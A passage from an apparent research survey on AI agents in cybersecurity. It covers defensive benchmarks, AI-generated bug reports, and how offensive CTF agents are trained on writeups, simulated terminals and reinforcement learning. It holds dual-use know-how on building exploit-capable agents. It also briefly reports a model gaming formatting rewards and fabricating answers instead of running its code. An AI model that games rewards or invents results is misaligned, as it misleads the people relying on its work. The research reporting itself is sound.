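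In the recognition task on one of the two datasets, every model identified all five attacks but also flagged innocent chunks. GPT-5 and its smaller version wrongly flagged 8 percent of 145 chunks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80 percent. Unusual file names and bursts of activity often misled the models. When an attack was real, their explanations were mostly accurate.

Even an 8 percent false alarm rate is high. One minute of innocent activity on one computer in that dataset filled 27 chunks, which would produce about two false alarms on average. An organisation with a thousand computers could not investigate alarms at that rate. The researchers intended the models to examine a small section of a log after something else had raised suspicion, which is a more realistic use. Tracing movement between machines was harder, and the best model found only 7 of 19 cases.

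Threat hunting means searching for an intruder when no alert has pointed to one. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave agents databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events. The best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8 percent of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half the events for every type of attacker activity. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 types, and the other models did not reach it for any. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that none of 11 models passed in a later round, which allowed 50 database queries per hunt.

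The scoring is strict, since an analyst who finds one clear sign of an intruder can start responding without listing every event. Simbian, which publishes the benchmark, also sells security agents and, according to SecurityBrief US, says its software makes models 95 percent accurate in customers' networks, so it benefits from showing that models do badly alone. But the scores are so low that a more lenient pass mark probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion for these models.

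Agents do much better when someone tells them what to look for. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on a public exercise from 2017 in which players investigate a defaced website and a ransomware attack by answering 31 questions. For most questions, the agent also received the answers to earlier ones. The researchers then repeated the test, giving the models only the question text, without the logs.

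| Model | Score with logs and tools | Score from questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any evidence, probably because its training data included the answers. The results for Terra and Fable 5 are a better measure of skill because those models could answer few of the questions from memory. These results suggest that 2026 models can competently follow an investigation through logs once an analyst has asked the right question, but choosing that question is a large part of threat hunting.

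Spending more also helped less reliably in defense than in attack. Raising DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased its success rate on CTFs from 76 to 86 percent, but raising it from $2.10 to $4.20 per question on the investigation added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.5, however, gained more from extra spending on the investigation than on CTFs. An agent that has misread the logs can run many more searches without discovering its mistake.

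None of these tests covers the rest of incident response. The agents did not have to shut out an intruder while a business kept operating, or decide whether to disconnect a hospital's server on incomplete evidence.

### Reports arrive faster than people can judge them

AI-generated vulnerability reports have changed the work of open-source maintainers. Stenberg (2026) explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that curl stopped paying bounties in February 2026 because so many reports described invented flaws. Later reports were more accurate, but several people often report the same flaw because they used the same tools.

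Each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because a developer can't dismiss them at a glance. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. At four hours each, the 45 reports that Anthropic's service sent curl in November would take one person four and a half working weeks to assess.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether the fix is right and when to release it. An agent that could reliably identify which security reports matter would therefore save curl's developers more time than one that writes patches.

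Some companies now filter their AI bug findings before sending them to maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. This moves much of the checking from volunteers to companies that can pay for it.

Smaller projects may have fewer reports but also fewer people to read them. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects received the most poor AI submissions and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools create more code to review on top of vulnerability reports, while many projects have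 no reliable funding.

A security fix can also be missing from the versions of a project that people run, even though developers have added it to the main code. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for these gaps. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that they used to be very hard to find and are now very easy. Anyone can read the fix, so an attacker can use it to find a flaw that is still open in the released version.

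### Weaker skill or fewer tests

The evidence for expert-level defence is much weaker than the evidence for attack, partly because researchers have tested defence less, as the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) confirms. Many of the defensive results also come from 2025 models, so comparing them with GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy would exaggerate the gap. When Kassianik and colleagues ran the same models on both kinds of task, neither attack nor defence was consistently ahead. GPT-5.5 did better on the CTFs and Opus 4.8 on the investigation.

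TheSOTA evidence on patching mostly lacks a human baseline. The best 2025 systems got about four patches in five right, but neither DARPA nor BountyBench tested professional developers, who also write incomplete fixes, on the same flaws. Current models may well be close to professional level at repairing a flaw that someone has already located and confirmed.

The weakness in threat hunting looks more real. Eleven models failed a test that resembles analysts' ordinary work. A plausible reason is that a hunting agent gets no signal when it overlooks something, so it can't guess and check as it would with an exploit. Newer models may have improved a good deal, but no trial has compared agents with professionals on defensive work, as one did when both attacked the same university network.

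### Who gains in the long run

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that when a software maker fixes a flaw, every attacker who knew about it permanently loses the ability to use it. Makers can also search their code before releasing it, and they know what it is supposed to do. If both sides have the same models, a maker who searches thoroughly should leave attackers little to find. DARPA expects its competition's technology to give defenders "a much-needed edge", and AI developers can increase that edge by giving defenders new models first.

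This argument works best if the supply of flaws is limited. Suppose that each month developers add 20 flaws to a large product and remove 10 percent of the existing ones. The total settles at 20 / 0.10, or 200. If AI doubles the removal rate to 20 percent, the total falls to 100. But if developers also use AI to write more code and add 40 flaws a month, the total goes back to 200. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are increasing security debt, the backlog of unfixed weaknesses.

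The pessimistic argument is that AI could help attackers exploit flaws sooner after a patch is released, leaving systems exposed for longer before the patch is installed. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a patch appears to work out the flaw and build an exploit, and a water utility takes 40 days to install the patch. The utility is exposed for 10 days. If an agent can build the exploit in one day, the exposure grows to 39 days. To get back to 10 days, the utility would have to install patches within 11 days.

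Maintainers often keep a flaw confidential while they prepare a fix, but this secrecy may no longer help as much either. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn small public clues into working exploits before the fix is ready, and that projects therefore have to patch and release faster.

Finding more flaws can temporarily increase the risk to organizations that install patches slowly, because attackers can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes. If a software maker goes from releasing one security patch a year to four, a slow utility has four exposed periods instead of one. Fixing the flaws is still worthwhile, since they were dangerous before anyone reported them. The defenders' advantage is therefore most convincing for products like browsers, whose makers can update most users automatically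 within days. It is much less convincing for industrial equipment and old business software, where an update may require a planned shutdown and the maker may no longer exist.

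## What a model gains from reading public security text

Tests of attack and defence measure what agents can do, but most reveal little about how the underlying models learned to do it. Public security text can contribute to these abilities during training or while an agent works on a task.

### How security text gets into pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl is a public archive of such pages, and FineWeb is a cleaned version of it with about 15 trillion tokens from 2013 to 2024. A crawler can pick up writeups on open blogs, software makers' advisories and CVE records. Model developers also train on public code repositories, which contain exploit code, security tools and the writeups that many CTF players store next to their scripts.

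Two projects trained classifiers to pick out the security text in FineWeb and got very different amounts. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) found 89.8 billion tokens, about 0.6 percent of the total, while *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) found 15.3 billion, about 0.1 percent. The share therefore depends heavily on what counts as security text. Removing near-copies reduced the *Primus* text to 2.57 billion tokens, so each document had appeared about six times on average. Such repetition makes memorisation more likely.

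Developers' filters can also remove security text by accident. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) found that FineWeb's language filter would exclude CVE descriptions because their abbreviations and code fragments don't look like English. Another well-known filter drops every page with a curly bracket, which is common in program code.

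Outsiders can't estimate the share for the leading models, even roughly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has at most about a page on data and training. Knowing which web pages a developer collected wouldn't be enough to calculate the share, because developers can show a model some sources more often than others, as Kassianik and colleagues did with text about attackers' methods.

### Training a general model further

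Open experiments get around this secrecy by training an existing general model further on a known collection of security text and testing it before and after.

Yu and colleagues, at Trend Micro, collected 191 million tokens from chosen sources and added 2.57 billion from FineWeb. About half of the chosen text was vulnerability records, a third came from security companies' websites, and only 5 percent came from blogs and news. Kassianik and colleagues, at Cisco, ran their own crawler and cut four terabytes of raw pages down to 5.1 billion tokens for Foundation-Sec-8B. Suryanto and colleagues used 11.8 billion tokens for RedSage, most of them from FineWeb. They mixed in general educational text to keep the model from forgetting other subjects, and added less than a billion tokens of hand-picked material, including penetration-testing writeups, hacking tutorials and tool manuals.

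| | Primus | Foundation-Sec-8B | RedSage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2.8 billion tokens | 5.1 billion tokens | 11.8 billion tokens |
| Base model | Llama 3.1-8B Instruct | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Classifying flaws by type of weakness | 59.1% → 67.8% | 63.0% → 72.0% | 63.5% → 78.4% |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 64.2% → 66.8% | 62.3% → 66.2% | 68.8% → 71.0% |
| General security questions | 85.6% → 86.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 92.0% → 92.6% |

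In each column, scores rose most on classifying flaws, where the model reads a CVE description and names the type of weakness behind it. This task is also the closest to the training text, because vulnerability databases pair descriptions with weakness types, and the collections may have contained some of the test's own pairs. Scores on general security questions barely changed.

Summary figures make the improvement look broader than it was. Yu and colleagues report a 15.88 percent gain, but they measure it on a total from which they subtract an error measure. On the five tests they score by accuracy, the average rose 2.8 points, from 65.9 to 68.7 percent. RedSage's average over nine security tests rose from 80.8 to 84.6 percent, and two tests about known vulnerabilities accounted for four fifths of that rise. Foundation-Sec-8B lost about a point on another security test and 2.4 points on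 a test of general knowledge.

The choice of text mattered more than the amount. Training on the hand-picked collection alone raised RedSage's average score by 3.6 points, compared with 1.9 points for the far larger web collection alone.

These experiments measure what more security text adds to base models that had already trained on a lot of it. RedSage's base model trained on 36 trillion tokens. If 0.6 percent of that was security text, as in FineWeb, the model had already seen more than 200 billion tokens of it, about 18 times as much as RedSage's entire collection. Before any extra training, it scored 80.8 percent on the nine tests, higher than the 76.9 percent Foundation-Sec-8B scored after extra training. The gains of a few points therefore don't show how much security text contributes overall. Measuring that would require pretraining a model without security text.

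These tests also provide little evidence of how well a model can act. The models had to choose an answer or classify a description, and Suryanto and colleagues excluded CTF benchmarks from their comparison because they are interactive. Their own questions on offensive skills and security tools come closest to practical work, and the further training raised scores on them by half a point or less. An agent benefits from knowing which command suits a situation, but it also has to run the command, interpret an unexpected error and decide what to do next. Projects that aim to build better agents, such as CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, train on trajectories instead.

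### Reading about a flaw during the task

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an agent gained from reading a flaw's published description. The study tested GPT-4, with a browser, a command line and web search, on 15 N-day vulnerabilities, mostly in web software. With the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts, and 40 percent of all its attempts succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one (7 percent). Nine other models failed every time, even with the description.

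GPT-4 can't have relied on memory for most of these flaws. Eleven of them became public after its training data ended, and it exploited nine of those. But it could search the web, so it may have read more about a flaw than the description.

Without the description, the agent seems mainly not to have known where to look. It identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases and exploited only one of the five. This is weak evidence that it also lacked skill, because an agent that finds the right flaw in only one run out of five gets only one try at exploiting it. At GPT-4's 40 percent success rate per attempt, one try at each of the five flaws would produce at most one success about a third of the time. The agent also searched badly, typically choosing one type of attack and trying variations of it without going back to test other types.

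A better scaffold made up for some of this. *xOffense* (2025) describes a follow-up in which teams of GPT-4 agents exploited up to 42 percent of 14 real web flaws within five attempts, without being given descriptions of the flaws. Fang and colleagues tested different flaws, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

The descriptions in *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of real flaws, include the approximate location, type and root cause. Results from BountyBench suggest that the type alone helps little. With no hints, only two of the eight agents that Zhang and colleagues tested found flaws at a rate clearly above zero. That number stayed at two when the agents were told the type of weakness, but rose to eight when they also received the title of the original bug report. Such titles often name the affected feature, so a few words about where to look probably helped more than the type.

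A CVE description can also be too short to work from. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes an agent system that could reliably reproduce 15 flaws when given full documentation, but reproduced only nine of them from the CVE descriptions alone. Without the patch, the system had to search the whole codebase and often ran out of budget. Without the advisory, it struggled to set up the vulnerable software and check the result.

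### Whether newer models still need the description

Open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 still benefited from vulnerability descriptions, especially over repeated attempts. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on the 40 web application flaws in *CVE-Bench* (2025). On a single attempt, the models succeeded an average of 15 percent of the time without the NVD's description and 19 percent with it. With 16 attempts, the rates were 17 percent without it and 31 percent with it. Without a description, the extra attempts probably repeated much the same failed search.

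GPT-5.5 also did better with hints. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), it exploited 16.1 percent of the vulnerabilities in a set of web applications when it had only each application's address, and 33.0 percent when it had more concrete hints, such as which pages were vulnerable. Even with those hints it failed on two thirds of the vulnerabilities, so finding the right place was not its only difficulty.

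A written description of a flaw may no longer help the strongest models much. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a vulnerable program and its patched version, both without source code. GPT-5.6 exploited 12 of 50 flaws without a description and 10 with one.

The agent could also get the same information by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, which shows what the maker changed. On 20 flaws without descriptions, GPT-5.6 exploited five when it had the patched version and two when it didn't. It at least triggered the flaw in 18 cases with the patched version and 11 without. GPT-5.6 therefore still benefited from clues about where to look, but it could get them from a patch without a written explanation.

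Models also find zero-days, which have no description or patch. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work, to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to escape the browser's sandbox.

Agents can succeed without looking anything up. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test on mobile apps, agents tried to fetch a web page in 28 of 124 successful runs and to search a vulnerability database in only four. The other runs may still have drawn on public text about flaws in the models' training data. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reconstructed a login bypass that had been public since November 2023.

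### Searching a collection of writeups

Writeups of other challenges can help an agent only by analogy, because unlike a CVE description, they don't describe its target. *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi et al., 2025) tested how much they help by giving an agent a searchable collection of 1,298 CTF writeups, excluding any from the competition series that supplied the 200 test challenges.

When the agent starts a subtask, CRAKEN's software turns it into a search query and retrieves passages from the collection. A model then checks whether the passages are relevant, writes a short hint and checks the hint against the passages. If a check fails, the software searches again or rewrites the hint. The baseline is the same agent without the collection.

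| Model | Solved without writeups | Solved with writeups |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved four more challenges out of 200 with the writeups, or six more with a search method that also follows links between related concepts. Across all five models, the average gain was 0.2 points. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

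Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with other kinds of material than with no collection at all, solving 17.5 percent of the challenges with code snippets and 16.0 percent with short exploit scripts. A script for a different program may only distract the agent, whereas a writeup explains why an attack worked. One challenge involved a faulty version of the cipher RC4, and the search found writeups about similar mistakes in programs using other ciphers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then solved the challenge, which no other agent in the comparison did.

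The description in Fang and colleagues' test made a far larger difference than these 1,298 writeups. A likely reason is that the models had already learned many general patterns in training but couldn't have learned where a particular program was broken. Newer models have probably learned more of these patterns, so a search would add less, although the models may also make better use of what they find.

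### What writing leaves out

Text is a good source of facts and known patterns, and a description or advisory can show an agent where to look. Text also teaches models how to use tools, but less evenly. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025) found that models met or came close to its expected expert level on 276 of 345 points of security knowledge. Of the 69 points where they fell short, 24 involved using tools and commands, many of them specialised. The paper attributes these gaps to the tools' rarity in pretraining text.

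Writeups mostly leave out things that matter a good deal in practice, such as failed attempts and the decision to drop a lead. In one of Wijayadi and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 pursued a flaw in font-processing code that ordinary input never reaches, while GPT-5.6 found a different flaw in the same program and exploited it. Of the 100 programs, 22 were exploited by at least one of the three agents. GPT-5.6 got no further than a crash on 2 of those 22, Claude Opus 5 on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17.

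Models also differ in how often they give up. In Shao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave up on 62 percent of the challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on 0.5 percent and usually kept going until it had used its whole budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up on 20 percent and solved the most. These models were probably trained on much of the same public text, so the differences more likely come from other parts of their training.

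The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models, which depend on what people have been able to write down. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) argues that a model can obtain experts' unwritten knowledge only by asking them. If much of a security expert's skill is unwritten, a model could read every published writeup and still be less skilled than the people who wrote them.

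A model may learn more from a text than its author set out to explain. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer experts' unstated knowledge from records of their decisions and explain it to novices. In security, though, the most complete records come from real penetration tests and mostly stay private.

Agents can acquire know-how by practising, as people do. In Fan and colleagues' system, a model examines each failed attempt, works out what probably went wrong, and rewrites the agent's instructions, tools and notes. The system tries several revisions and continues with the most promising one. The model's parameters stay the same, and no expert gives advice. With at most 16 attempts per task, these agents had an average solve rate 13.6 percentage points higher than agents that made 16 attempts without revision.

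On CVE-Bench without descriptions of the flaws, revising the agents in response to their failures raised the average success rate from 17 to 31 percent. Unrevised agents reached the same rate when given the descriptions. The system also solved a CTF challenge that only 4.1 percent of 1,096 human teams had solved. The first version of the agent used up its attempts trying to forge a login cookie. After three rounds of revision, the agent found that the server's responses leaked information and used the leak to recover the administrator's password.

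This kind of practice depends on a clear sign of success. Threat hunting lacks one, so missing know-how is probably a greater obstacle in defence than in attack.

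## Turning writeups and old competitions into practice for agents

CTF competitions suit practice because capturing a flag is a clear sign of success, and players have published thousands of writeups explaining how they did it. Developers can include these in pretraining like any other text. Using them to train an agent takes more work, because a writeup isn't a log of what the player did on the computer.

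### Training directly on writeups

Suppose a player writes that she decompiled a program, saw that it checked the password one character at a time, and wrote a script to recover the password. That may be enough for a human reader, but an agent has to choose each command based on the output it sees. The writeup doesn't include that output, which may have been two thousand lines from the decompiler, with only ten that mattered.

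Writeups also leave out most failed attempts, so a model trained only on them has few examples of sensible responses to error messages. Its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where its next choice is likely to be worse.

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model fairly directly on walkthroughs. They collected more than 500 from two public practice platforms, extracted the commands and outputs, and had a language model invent the thought that might have preceded each command, which gave them about 14,000 steps. After ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce its examples, their model solved one of 33 tasks on one test and three of 40 on another, the same as before. Tests this small could miss a modest improvement. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* lists an earlier, more successful project, Cipher (2024), which used 300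 writeups to bring a model with 7 billion parameters level with one ten times its size.

### A model that plays the computer

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) uses language models to invent what writeups leave out. The original systems for most old challenges no longer run, so one model simulates the contestant and another simulates the computer.

The researchers started with writeups from CTFtime. They removed links and web formatting, dropped anything shorter than 1,000 characters, and used the model DeepSeek-V3 to fill in missing details such as the challenge description and the list of files. They kept only writeups that contained a flag they could check, which left 6,188.

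The contestant model receives the description and the list of files, as a player would. The terminal model also has the writeup and the flag. No commands are run. Instead, the terminal model responds to each one with output that a real machine might plausibly print. If the contestant keeps making mistakes or pursues a dead end, the terminal model can add a short hint. The researchers found that the contestant seldom reached the flag without these hints.

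An invented challenge might consist of a photograph and a locked archive whose password, according to the writeup, is in the photograph's description field. The contestant lists the files, and the terminal returns plausible made-up names and sizes. The contestant then tries several common passwords, which the terminal rejects. After the fifth, the terminal adds a hint that a picture can contain more than the visible image. The contestant reads the photograph's metadata, finds an odd word, opens the archive with it and submits the flag. The contestant's instructions forbid it to mention the hint, so its reasoning reads as if it had thought of checking the photograph by itself.

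The researchers generated three such runs per writeup, each with at most 40 turns. They kept a run only if the contestant submitted exactly the right flag and used one properly formatted command per turn. Another model checked that the run was consistent with the writeup, and the researchers also dropped very long runs. These filters left 9,464 trajectories, about half of the 18,564 that three runs per writeup would produce.

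The terminal's output and the contestant's mistakes are both somewhat artificial. A simulated terminal that has been given the answer may print the flag after a command that would have failed on a real machine. The contestant was instructed to make mistakes on purpose and to take at least ten steps, whereas a real player goes wrong because she believes something false about the system and has to discover that it is false. Staged mistakes can still show what an error looks like and how to carry on after it.

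Even so, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on these trajectories improved its results on three sets of CTF challenges. It solved 108 of the 323 challenges (33.4 percent), up from 71 (22.0 percent).

Training on more challenges helped, and so did training on more trajectories per writeup. When the researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter version on only a tenth of the challenges, it did slightly worse on the easiest set than with no training. With all the challenges, its score on that set rose from 60.4 to 73.6 percent. On the university-level set, it solved 11 of 192 challenges after training on one trajectory per writeup, and 19 after training on three.

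### Old challenges on real machines

The same five researchers then replaced the imitation terminal with working systems. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues took 658 challenges from Arizona State University's archive and used a language model to write the files that set up each one on an isolated machine. This took about half a second per challenge, whereas an expert can need up to an hour. 650 of the systems started and responded properly in all three trials. They also tested a tenth of the challenges by hand, since a challenge can start properly and still be impossible to solve.

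Two open-weight models attempted the challenges and captured flags in 1,006 runs across 274 challenges. The researchers kept at most two runs per challenge so that easy ones wouldn't dominate, which left 486 trajectories. All the commands in these trajectories were actually run, and the errors were real.

| Test set | Qwen3-32B before training | After *Cyber-Zero* training | After CTF-Dojo training |
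|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 high-school challenges) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192 university challenges) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (40 professional challenges) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The model trained on real runs solved only five fewer challenges than the one trained on invented runs, though it had about a twentieth as many runs to learn from. In a closer comparison, between the 14-billion-parameter versions, training on 486 real runs gave a score of 71.4 percent on the high-school set, while training on a tenth of the invented runs, probably around 950, gave 58.2 percent. A real run therefore seems to improve a model more than an invented one does. But an invented run needs only a writeup, and far more writeups survive than working challenges.

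Before each attempt, the researchers could also change incidental details of a system, such as file locations and port numbers. Over four attempts per challenge, the model Qwen3-Coder solved 211 different challenges with these changes and 169 without. Some of this gain doesn't reflect skill, because setting up the system again also gave badly configured challenges another chance to work.

All these scores are now out of date. The best model in the 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 39.0 percent of the 323 challenges, and by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded in most of its attempts at AISI's expert-tier tasks. The experiments are still useful as evidence about training, because leading developers publish much less about how they train their models.

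### What a writeup of the same challenge is worth

Zhuo and colleagues also measured how much writeups help an agent collect successful runs. Six models attempted the 658 challenges with and without the matching writeups as hints. On average, the models solved 168 challenges without the writeups and 217 with them.

That is a gain of 7.4 percentage points over the whole collection, but only 150 challenges had a writeup. The other 508 were the same in both conditions. If results on those didn't change, all 49 extra solutions came from the 150, and the success rate on them rose by

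49 / 150 ≈ 0.33

or about 33 points. The true figure may be somewhat different, since a model can solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next without any hint.

By the same calculation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 45 points on the covered challenges and DeepSeek-V3 about 15. Claude was the strongest of the six models without hints, so writeups did not help only weak models. Even with a writeup, an agent still has to turn the explanation into commands that work.

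The gain is also far larger than the 0.2 points that Shao and colleagues found with writeups of other challenges, so most of the benefit seems specific to the challenge the writeup covers. To make that benefit carry over to other challenges, Zhuo and colleagues deleted the writeups from the successful runs and then trained a model on those runs. In the training data, the agent therefore appears to have had the right idea unaided.

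Such examples may not be the best ones to learn from. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, compared teachers that had seen the solution with teachers that hadn't. Their task was Linux privilege escalation, in which an agent starts with an ordinary user's account and must gain full control of the machine. For each kind of teacher, they trained a small student model on 2,000 successful runs, including the teacher's full reasoning. The student of the uninformed teacher succeeded in 73.2 percent of 500 test runs, and the student of the informed teacher in 65.2 percent. A teacher that knows the answer can go straight to the right file without showing the student why to look there.

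The uninformed teacher was better only because it could solve the tasks without a hint. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't solve most of the CTF-Dojo challenges, so a run with a hint was more useful than no run. Stronger teachers need writeups for fewer challenges, so this use of writeups should become less important as models improve.

### Security knowledge or the habits of an agent

A gain of ten points is large for 486 examples covering only 274 challenges. The model's pretraining data probably already included a great deal about security, so it may have learned mainly how to work as an agent, issuing one command at a time, reading the output before continuing, and changing course when something fails.

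*Cyber-Zero* includes results for models trained on software engineering. These models had learned to fix bugs in real projects by working through a command line, so they already had practice as agents. The table compares their scores on the 323 CTF challenges with those of general models of the same size.

| Model | Before security training | After security training |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% |
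| Software-engineering model, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |
| General model, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Software-engineering model, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that skill at fixing software doesn't carry over to security. The researchers found that the smaller software-engineering model failed even at following instructions, apparently because it had adapted too closely to its earlier tasks. A model that can't follow a test's format scores zero regardless of its security knowledge.

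The security training then brought it almost exactly level with the general model. Much of its 16.7-point gain must have been a recovery of ordinary abilities, since the general model could already solve 10.8 percent of the challenges without any security trajectories. For this model at least, habits explain a large part of the improvement. The comparison is flawed, though, because the models may have had different starting points. The software-engineering models descend from a coding version of Qwen2.5, but the two papers by Zhuo's group report identical scores for the general models while labeling them as the standard version in one paper and the coding version in the other.

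Results from repeated attempts are some evidence that training did more than make the model more reliable. If the untrained model could already solve the same challenges occasionally, it should catch up when it gets more tries. On the university-level set, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7 percent of challenges in one attempt, and the untrained one solved 2.0 percent. The trained model was still ahead at five attempts, the most the researchers tested.

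None of these projects reports a control experiment in which the same model is trained on equally many trajectories, of the same length and in the same scaffold, that don't involve security. The tasks could include repairing a broken installation or finding a figure in a large set of files. If that model gained eight of the ten points on CTF challenges, little of the improvement would be due to the security content of the writeups and challenges, whereas a gain of two would mean that most of it was.

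### Learning from success alone

Fine-tuning on trajectories needs someone, or some model, to solve each challenge first. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs only the challenge and a program that recognises success. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same challenge several times. If attempt i earns the reward r_i and the average reward in the group is r̄, the attempt's advantage is

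A_i = r_i − r̄

Training makes the choices in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts capture the flag, and the reward is 1 for a capture and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards.

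If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. When the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is

1 − (1 − p)^8

If a model has probability p of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts is 57 percent when p is 10 percent, but only 8 percent when p is 1 percent. Challenges far beyond the model's ability therefore use up computing time, and the model learns almost nothing from them. Human solutions can still help indirectly, since fine-tuning on worked examples can raise p enough for practice to begin.

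Kong and colleagues combined walkthroughs with practice. Ordinary fine-tuning on their walkthroughs had been useless, but they got more out of them by having the model propose each next step several times and rewarding proposals that matched the expert's. They then let the model practise on live CTF challenges. It completed three of 33 penetration-testing tasks after either stage alone and eight after both. On the 40 Cybench challenges, it solved five after the walkthrough stage alone, four after practice alone, and six after both. The evidence for combining the stages is therefore mostly the gain of five tasks on the penetration-testing test.

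The same method can train agents for defensive work when the answers have a standard form. *Minerva* (2026) rewards a model for naming the attack technique or type of weakness in a piece of threat intelligence, with partial credit for a nearly correct label. The labels come from public catalogues such as ATT&CK, a list of attackers' known techniques. Published work supplies the correct answers, and nobody has to write out the reasoning.

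### Challenges made by a program

Old competitions are limited in supply, and some researchers now generate challenges instead. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote a program that produces puzzles from 50 kinds of cipher or protocol weakness, with random keys and a random flag. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a pool of 5,000 puzzles and no human solutions. They had to restrict training to the easy puzzles because the model captured the flag so rarely on harder ones that it learned to earn the small rewards for tidy formatting instead.

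After training, the model solved about 90 percent of the easy test puzzles at least once in eight attempts. Its score before training is unclear, because the tables imply 10 percent and the introduction gives 35 percent. The 10 percent figure matches the untrained model's score on puzzles of all difficulties, so 35 percent may be the fairer baseline for the easy ones.

The training record suggests, more clearly than the final scores do, that the model quickly learned to use its tools but only gradually learned to break ciphers. At first it often wrote a working program and then made up an answer instead of running it. The share of programs that ran without errors rose from 39 to 56 percent, mostly in the first 30 of about 250 training steps. The share of answers in the correct format rose from 40 to nearly 80 percent in the first 50 steps. The share of puzzles solved rose more gradually,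 from 10 to 30 percent over the whole of training.

Little of this transferred to ordinary CTF challenges. On 120 problems from picoCTF, the version trained without hints went from solving about 7 percent to 8 percent, and the version trained with hints reached 18 percent. Most of the problems included files that the agent couldn't handle well, so the test may understate what the agent learned.

Normann and colleagues got much better results on their Linux task in 2026. They wrote ten generators that each plant one kind of weakness in a fresh machine with random user names, passwords and file locations. They kept every specific value used in the test out of training. Their 4-billion-parameter model can run on a single consumer graphics card. It succeeded in 40.8 percent of 120 test runs before training, 79.2 percent after fine-tuning on a teacher's runs, and 93.3 percent after reinforcement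 learning. Training the final version cost about $121.

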